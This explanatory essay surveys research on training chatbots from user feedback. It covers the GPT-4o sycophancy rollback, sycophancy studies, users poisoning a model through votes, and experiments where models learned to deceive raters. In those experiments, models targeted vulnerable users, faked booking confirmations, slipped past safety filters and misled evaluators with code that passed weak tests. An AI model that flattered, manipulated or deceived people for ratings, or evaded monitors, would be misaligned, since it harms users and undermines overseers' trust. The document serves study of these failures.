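All of these loops rely on most feedback being sincere. In the experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), one ordinary user, with only prompts and up or down votes, made lasting changes to how a feedback-trained model answered everyone. The changes included invented facts, false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. A coordinated group could presumably do more. One person's votes would count for less in a product that learns from millions of people and several other rewards, but rare subjects get few votes, so a small number could still determine the model's answers on them.

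The result suggests that feedback can add claims to a model as well as bring out abilities it already has, but users can vote for a claim without checking whether it is true.

Several of the practices already described work as defences. A developer can limit how much any one account contributes, as OpenAI did with customers' prompts for InstructGPT. Retraining in batches leaves time to inspect the data, and tests before each release can catch a general decline in quality, though they would probably miss a single planted falsehood. Annotators who look things up can outvote users on matters of fact.

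Filtering out suspect users is the most direct defence, but it also discards good data. Against the trolls who reversed their labels, Ju and colleagues' best filter caught 83% of the false labels, but only 54% of the labels it removed were false. The filter measures how often a user disagrees with a model trained on everyone's data, so it can't distinguish a troll from an honest user whose needs differ from the majority's. Making it stricter to exclude more trolls will also exclude more of these honest users.

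## When users reward agreement

Feedback can teach a model the wrong behavior even when every user is sincere. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding over an old quarrel. He may well give a thumbs-up to "You did what was right for you" and not react to a reply that asks how his sister felt. A filter for trolls should not remove his click, because he is sincere. If enough people click this way, training on their clicks makes a model sycophantic. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case in a live product, though almost everything known about its causes comes from OpenAI.

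### The update and its withdrawal

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and in the model's first year OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, the company tested many small training changes separately and then merged them. It began rolling out the April update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

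According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), users had shared screenshots of ChatGPT praising whatever they wrote, and one person said on Reddit that it had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so the problem may have started before the version that OpenAI withdrew.

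In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a second explanation, on May 2, it said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (information ChatGPT keeps about a user) and fresher data. One of the changes was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

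OpenAI has not published the weights or said what the primary signal measured. The first of the two accounts describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, while the second presents them as new in this update. OpenAI may have used them differently before, but neither account explains the difference.

### How a change of weights flips the answer

A reward that used to prevent sycophancy can stop doing so once a user signal is added to it. In an invented example, a user describes his plan to leave his job and live off selling paintings, and asks what the chatbot thinks. The honest reply points out that he has sold two paintings in three years. The flattering reply calls the plan brave. The main reward scores the honest reply 1.0 higher, but the user signal scores the flattering one 1.5 higher.

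With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on the user signal, the honest reply leads by 0.7 × 1.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, it trails by 0.125. The two replies tie when the user signal's weight is 0.4.

The formula for the optimal policy turns these leads into probabilities. If the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, the odds of the honest one become $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The table uses $\beta = 0.05$.

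| Weight of the user signal | Lead of the honest reply | Probability of the honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | +0.25 | 99% |
| 0.35 | +0.125 | 92% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.45 | −0.125 | 8% |

Both rewards give each reply the same score as before, yet the model goes from almost always being honest to almost always flattering. A larger $\beta$ would make the change more gradual.

Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI suspects happened. Using the same numbers, suppose that three changes each cut the honest reply's lead by 0.125. A developer who tests them one at a time finds each leaves the honest reply 92% likely. Merging all three takes the lead from 0.25 to −0.125, and the probability falls to 8%.

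### Why the tests passed

OpenAI ran several checks before launch, but none of the formal ones measured sycophancy. Its offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and a model that agrees too readily with well-meaning people can pass those. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

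The A/B test gave the update to a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. But the new reward also came from thumbs ratings, so the test probably had the same bias. If the man with the paintings compared the two replies, he would prefer the flattering one, and the more sycophantic model would win.

The only warning came from the experienced model designers who talk to each new version before release, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some worried about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI weighed these vague misgivings against good metrics and launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

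### What people think of an adviser who agrees

The best evidence on how people respond to agreement comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Four were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

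The researchers used three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice, with human answers for comparison. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The researchers used a language model to label whether each reply affirmed the user's action.

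On average, models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts and with the user in 47% of the cases involving harmful acts. On the advice requests, they affirmed the user 48% more than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because Cheng and colleagues report each model's difference from the human rate of 39%. That would put the average model at about 87%. The rates exclude replies that neither affirmed nor disapproved. On the advice requests, this left a median of 885 of 3,027 replies per model, so most of the models' advice took no explicit side.

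Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how agreement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts based on Reddit posts. The community had judged the poster wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster or agreed with the community, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

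The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on scales from 1 to 7 after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

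Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more. Of those who had read a sycophantic reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in the messages they wrote, compared with 75% of the others. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how right people felt. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People rated the supposed human higher, but the sycophantic text swayed them just as much when they believed an AI had written it.

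Every effect in the table was smaller when people talked about their own lives, and the effect on willingness to make amends shrank by more than half, but all remained clear. No outsider had judged these conflicts, so some of the participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been right. The study had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the differences combine the effect of flattery with that of criticism. A reply that asked good questions might have fallen somewhere between. All participants lived in the United States, and most had one brief encounter.

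The two lower rows matter most for training. Participants rated the quality of a reply just after reading it, which is close to giving a thumbs-up, and they gave higher ratings to the reply that made people less willing to make amends. They also often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". That may explain why the April update caused an outcry while subtler agreement doesn't. Users notice when a chatbot praises everything they write, but one that takes their side in a quarrel can seem fair.

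### How strongly training data favours agreement

Researchers suspected that human preferences contributed to sycophancy well before the GPT-4o update. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers, as summarized in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026). These preferences became the usual explanation for sycophancy, but two papers from late 2026 suggest that it is only partly right.

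Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether the agreement that people reward is inappropriate, since agreeing with a user who is right is simply correct. They had a language model grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim justified that agreement. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 test items. The team applied it to three collections of human preferences.

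Each margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, judging as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
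| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall the preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two replies most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference also appears in cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the general claim that people teach models to flatter. They add that a model might still learn from valid claims the crude lesson that agreement is rewarded.

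The last column is more troubling for training on users. When people were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the paid crowdworkers and annotators hardly rewarded agreement or slightly penalised it, while visitors to Chatbot Arena, who were judging replies to their own questions, rewarded it strongly. This fits the results of Cheng and colleagues, who also studied personal conflicts. Having users judge replies instead of annotators narrows the judge gap, but on this kind of question it may make the model more sycophantic.

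That comparison needs some caution. The reported categories include any with more than 100 examples, and in the smallest ones chance alone could shift a margin by over ten points. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the replies. Paid annotators also favored agreement on contested moral claims, where the HH-RLHF margin was +14.7.

### Sycophancy without user feedback

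Yang and colleagues tested how much of a model's sycophancy exists before preference training. They ran the same three tests on every copy of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

The first test gives the model a mathematical or medical question and, if it answers correctly, measures whether it abandons the answer under increasingly forceful objections. The second describes a person with a particular opinion and measures how often the model adopts that opinion. The third scores replies to requests for advice on criteria such as whether they validate the user or accept a doubtful premise. The table shows percentages averaged over the three model families, and higher means more sycophantic.

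| Test | Pretrained only | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Adopts the user's opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flatters when giving advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

The large increases came during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The biggest later increase came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, when OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8 to 93.5. Yang and colleagues also looked for the internal pattern of activity that goes with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. They treat this result as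 suggestive rather than as proof of cause.

These results do more to rule out preference training on fixed pairs of answers as a cause of sycophancy than to rule out user feedback. The three models learned from such pairs through DPO or a similar method, whereas OpenAI added a reward from live ratings to reinforcement learning. Still, dropping thumbs data is unlikely to eliminate sycophancy, because fine-tuned models have already learned to agree, and feedback that favours agreement makes them agree more.

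Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't avoid the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instructed an automated judge to reward values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, then used its grades to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions. The experiment shows that this effect can happen, but not how common it is.

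They found a larger effect from giving a model information about the user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it. The users were synthetic, and each model answered a single prepared message per test. The result still supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory, and suggests that the effect is broader than the company could see in 2025. Training does not cause this effect, so fixing the reward would not remove it.

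### The weights or the signal

OpenAI and its critics drew different lessons from April 2025. OpenAI concluded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It still described thumbs ratings as useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, welcomed the company's openness but thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, since nobody understands all the ways it can fail. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, objected to any reward that comes from users. He argued that a model that cheats on such a reward manipulates the users, whereas one that cheats on a mathematics reward produces bad mathematics.

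Much of the dispute is about whether one set of weights can be safe for every request. In the invented example, the main reward favoured honesty by 1.0, but that lead will vary between requests. With a weight of 0.3 on the user signal, the honest reply wins only if its lead on the main reward is above 0.64 (0.45 ÷ 0.7). Reducing the weight to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.17. Any weight above zero leaves some requests on which the flattering reply wins. These will tend to be requests where the main reward differs least between the replies, such as a family quarrel with no correct answer. OpenAI can make such cases rarer by adjusting the weights, but Lowe is right that it can't rule them out.

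A possible compromise is to use ratings only to test a finished model, never to train it. That would remove the incentive to flatter during training, but it wouldn't have stopped the April launch, which went ahead because of users' ratings in the A/B test. Another is a constraint like the one Han and colleagues suggest for hearts. A tight enough limit would exclude the flattering reply in the example, but training could still favor flattery where the main reward is nearly the same for each reply.

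OpenAI's preferred remedy, measuring long-term satisfaction, may also reward flattery. After one conversation, participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them. People may tire of flattery over months, but if they don't, measuring satisfaction over a longer period would reward the same behaviour more slowly. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies have much reason to distinguish flattery from real help, because agreement also brings users back.

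Measures that don't depend on users' approval look more promising. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and checking preference data before training, so that the data doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting. Yang and colleagues want developers to consider sycophancy when they select examples for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, too. Neither team has shown how well its proposal would work in a large commercial model.

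### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to offer some users an optional early trial and to provide more detailed notes on known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

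OpenAI's later claims of improvement are encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from the company itself. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and said that GPT-5 had reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. The article also cites two outside studies, in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce beliefs that may be delusional. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced by 65–80% the responses to people in emotional distress that fell short of the company's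 standards.

The remaining sycophancy may be harder to spot. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and asked whether it agreed. It began, "I agree with part of that". In a fresh conversation, she claimed that social media had made people lonelier, and the reply began, "Broadly, yes". Both answers then added qualifications, and ChatGPT may have agreed more with the second claim because it has better support. Two conversations prove little, but neither reply looks sycophantic on its own, so developers need paired tests to detect this kind of shift.

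On October 14, 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. According to the Tom's Guide article *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes*, the new version names honesty and transparency among five central values and drops most of the detailed style instructions, so that tone can follow each person's preferences. Adapting tone doesn't have to mean adapting conclusions, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results on user profiles are a reason to test whether models keep the two separate.

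On the same day, eight American states sued the company. Arizona's complaint accuses it of hiding features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. "Uniquely" fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophancy was common across models from seven developers. No court has established the states' allegations, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

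OpenAI made its latest correction two weeks later, on October 29, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free and Go versions of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattery. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's safety report, the new version made more factual errors than the early October version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the August model. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter, and the score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test for such questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 even after adjusting for length. On the test's hardest questions, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

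The decline doesn't show that honesty requires flattery, and the Oxford study of warmer models found that warmth reduced accuracy. OpenAI changed length and tone together, and shorter answers have less room for the qualifications that make health advice correct, which could explain some of the decline. The company released no comparative figures on how much flattery the update removed.

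## When a model learns to influence the people who rate it

A flattering answer earns a good rating because the user already wants to hear it. Training can also raise ratings by changing what the user believes, or by keeping bad news from him. Suppose a man asks a shopping assistant for an 8K television, and the shop has none. If the assistant finds him one elsewhere, he gives it five stars. If it falsely claims that a model in the shop supports 8K, he may also give it five stars, because he doesn't yet know the claim is false. The reward is the same in both cases, so training reinforces whichever answer the model gave.

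The experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) are about what the paper calls feedback gaming. In feedback gaming, the model exploits a weakness in how people give ratings, such as their inability to see that a claim is false. The paper keeps the older term, feedback tampering, for deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values.

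### Four simulated services

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk to simulated users. In three of the four settings, the same model also played the user and rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini did both in the advice setting, where Llama wasn't realistic enough.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
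|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

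In each round, the chatbot held new conversations. The researchers took the highest-rated sixteenth of them as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and trained the chatbot on both with KTO, the method that learns from individually labelled answers. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations. This imitates how a company might keep retraining a live product on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

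Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the advice conversations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. This surprised the researchers because their method explores only by random sampling. The model had to drift towards a harmful answer by chance before training could reinforce it. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist said she was thinking of selling medicine taken from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and suggested how to avoid detection.

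Google's Gemma 2 models showed the same pattern at sizes up to 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which trained models only to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably, so KTO itself was probably not the cause.

### When one user in fifty is vulnerable

At first, every simulated user gave ratings the chatbot could exploit. This is implausible for therapy, since many people value hearing a hard truth, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as, for example, very trusting of the chatbot, rewarded encouragement, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits and give everyone else appropriate advice.

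Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. Training would then favour a model that encourages vulnerable users and gives other users sound advice.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating if 2% are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 8.02 |

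Targeting gives the highest average, but only by 0.10 points. A developer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

The chatbot doesn't have to be certain about who is vulnerable. If the probability is $p$, encouragement earns more when

$$9p + 2(1-p) > 4p + 8(1-p)$$

which holds when $p$ is above 6/11, or about 55%. Any clue that raises the probability past that point is enough. Williams and colleagues tested this with an arbitrary clue. In one version, half the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, red instead of blue. The chatbot learned to target those who liked red, and learned it faster than when the profile described gullibility. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable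 users and 20% of those with others.

Paid annotation gives a model fewer such opportunities, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals a lot about herself in her messages, and a product with memory stores it. A chatbot can use this information to adapt to her weaknesses as well as her needs.

### What the safeguards missed

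Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the chatbot looked safer than it was.

Those tests had mostly missed the problem anyway. Many of the harmful chatbots scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. This would be expected if the harmful behaviour appears only with certain users, since a general test rarely contains the clues that trigger it.

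Testing directly for manipulation can also miss it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) ranked leading models by how often they manipulated others in five simulated tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in a sales task. The study compared different models, so it doesn't measure the effect of training on feedback, but it suggests that a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

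The second safeguard worked better. GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones, so they couldn't become good examples even if they had high ratings. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting.

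In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would soon discover a false confirmation, but they might never suspect a remark about the weather. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that passed. Each round rewards the highest-rated conversations that pass the filter, which pushes the model towards harmful behaviour that the filter misses.

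The researchers also let a trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. This reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, and a developer who relied on it could mistake manipulation for concern for the user.

### From simulated users to real ones

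These experiments show that a fairly simple training method will teach a model to find and exploit any users who reward harmful answers. They can't show how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that determined the ratings. Some of the conditions were also artificial. The booking tool consistently failed, and simulated users in the advice setting had a good experience when they tried something harmful. Every conversation received a rating, though real users rarely give one. In three settings the chatbot and the user were copies of one model, which may have made the user easier to influence than a person would be.

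Williams and colleagues thought testing on real people would be too costly and ethically difficult. They point out that the best-known reports of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. A few news reports can't establish that the training caused the chatbots' behavior.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later found a similar trade-off when they trained models to win customers, votes and social media engagement from simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The harmful behaviour appeared even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so disinformation could still appear in only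 a minority of posts after nearly tripling.

The best evidence from real users comes from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude models to screen and grade 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs, or lead them to judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Moderate or severe potential for any of these effects appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

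In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users later regretted following Claude's advice. A few who had sent messages Claude wrote for them afterwards said the words weren't really theirs.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but also that people may want to defer to the chatbot. The data is observational and doesn't show that training on thumbs ratings caused the answers. People who seek reassurance may also be more likely to click thumbs-up when they get it. Still, the data makes Williams and colleagues' central assumption that some real users reward answers that may harm them more plausible.

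### Whether paid evaluators are misled too

Annotators are harder to target individually, but a model might still learn arguments that fool most of them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

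The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other came from the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors. For programming, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly write simple tests.

New evaluators then judged the models' output from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

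| | Questions, reward from past judgements | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers that evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, although the models hardly became more accurate. In the first column, the evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote a few more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

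In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that training had cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The chatbot usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it because it never saw the passage, so training could reward little except persuasiveness. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

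Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and a newer Llama model, and gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the evaluation with people, the other question-answering experiment or the programming experiment.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted online, includes a reply from Wen's side. Wen's side argues that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document.

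The original study used real evaluators, and nobody disputes that the trained models misled them more often. It is still doubtful whether ordinary training on annotators' judgements would have the same effect. If a correct answer is possible and the reward can detect it, honesty may be the easier way to score well. The critics don't dispute the general incentive to mislead, but they treat user feedback as the more clearly established danger. Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users.

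### Asking after the consequences

The man with the television would give a different rating a week later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the judgement at that point, or simulating the wait. Let $s$ be the true state of affairs, such as whether the television shows 8K, and $U(s)$ how well the purchase serves the user. In simplified form, the value he expects straight after the conversation is

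$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is his belief, which the chatbot's answer has just influenced. The value in hindsight is

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

where $P$ is a prediction of the true state that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told him.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to him, an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. After the false claim he is 95% sure that the television shows 8K, so he expects a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An honest answer would have led him to buy nothing, so the false claim scores 0.90 higher on immediate feedback. In hindsight, the purchase is worth −1, so the honest answer scores 1 higher.

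Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones is unethical, so Liang and colleagues used language models to simulate both the user and the consequences. In each task, the chatbot could see a table of three products, restaurants or courses that was hidden from the user. The simulated user asked questions, made a choice, learned something about how it turned out, and then compared the chatbot's service with an alternative. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. Control models learned from comparisons made before the outcome was known.

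When simulated users gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their choices fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When users gave feedback after seeing how their choices turned out, satisfaction and value rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, who shopped for items that had to meet assigned requirements. Participants rated the chatbot after making their choice, learned whether any item they bought met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then return the item. The value of a choice was −1 for an unsuitable item, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid.

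| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the choice | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings are almost identical, although one led most of its users to a choice they regretted. An A/B test that collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings at the end of each conversation, like the one OpenAI ran before its April 2025 update, would probably have found no difference between the chatbots.

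The training also affected other tasks. On the TrustLLM benchmark, the average score for avoiding made-up content was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training with immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. The change in sycophancy was small.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be accurate to remove the incentive to deceive, because nothing the chatbot tells the user can change them. But a wrong simulation would still teach wrong advice, since the chatbot would learn to recommend whatever turns out well in the simulation. In the shop, a table recorded whether each television showed 8K, but no such table exists for a question like whether to leave a marriage. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over several stages. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

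### Why retention is a poor substitute

Companies can't simulate the consequences of most advice, but they can see who comes back. Retention resembles feedback given in hindsight, since people who have suffered from bad advice might leave. But as in Chai's month-long test, the signal comes slowly and doesn't show which answers kept people coming back. It is also noisy. If half of new users are still active after a month, a standard formula for an A/B test of two model versions requires about 160,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a percentage point.

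One way to avoid the delay is to predict engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trained a small recommendation model on rewards from a larger one that predicts how a particular user would respond. The predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with users' actual ratings, which means they explained about half of the variation. This method gives a reward for every recommendation, but the reward still depends on the user's predicted reaction, so a false claim that pleases the user would also score well.

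Training on users' real behaviour doesn't solve that problem either. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that user signals are less open to reward hacking than a reward model because they directly reflect what people prefer. In a live test, training on those signals raised time in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. But time in the app doesn't measure whether viewers are glad they stayed or wish they had stopped earlier.

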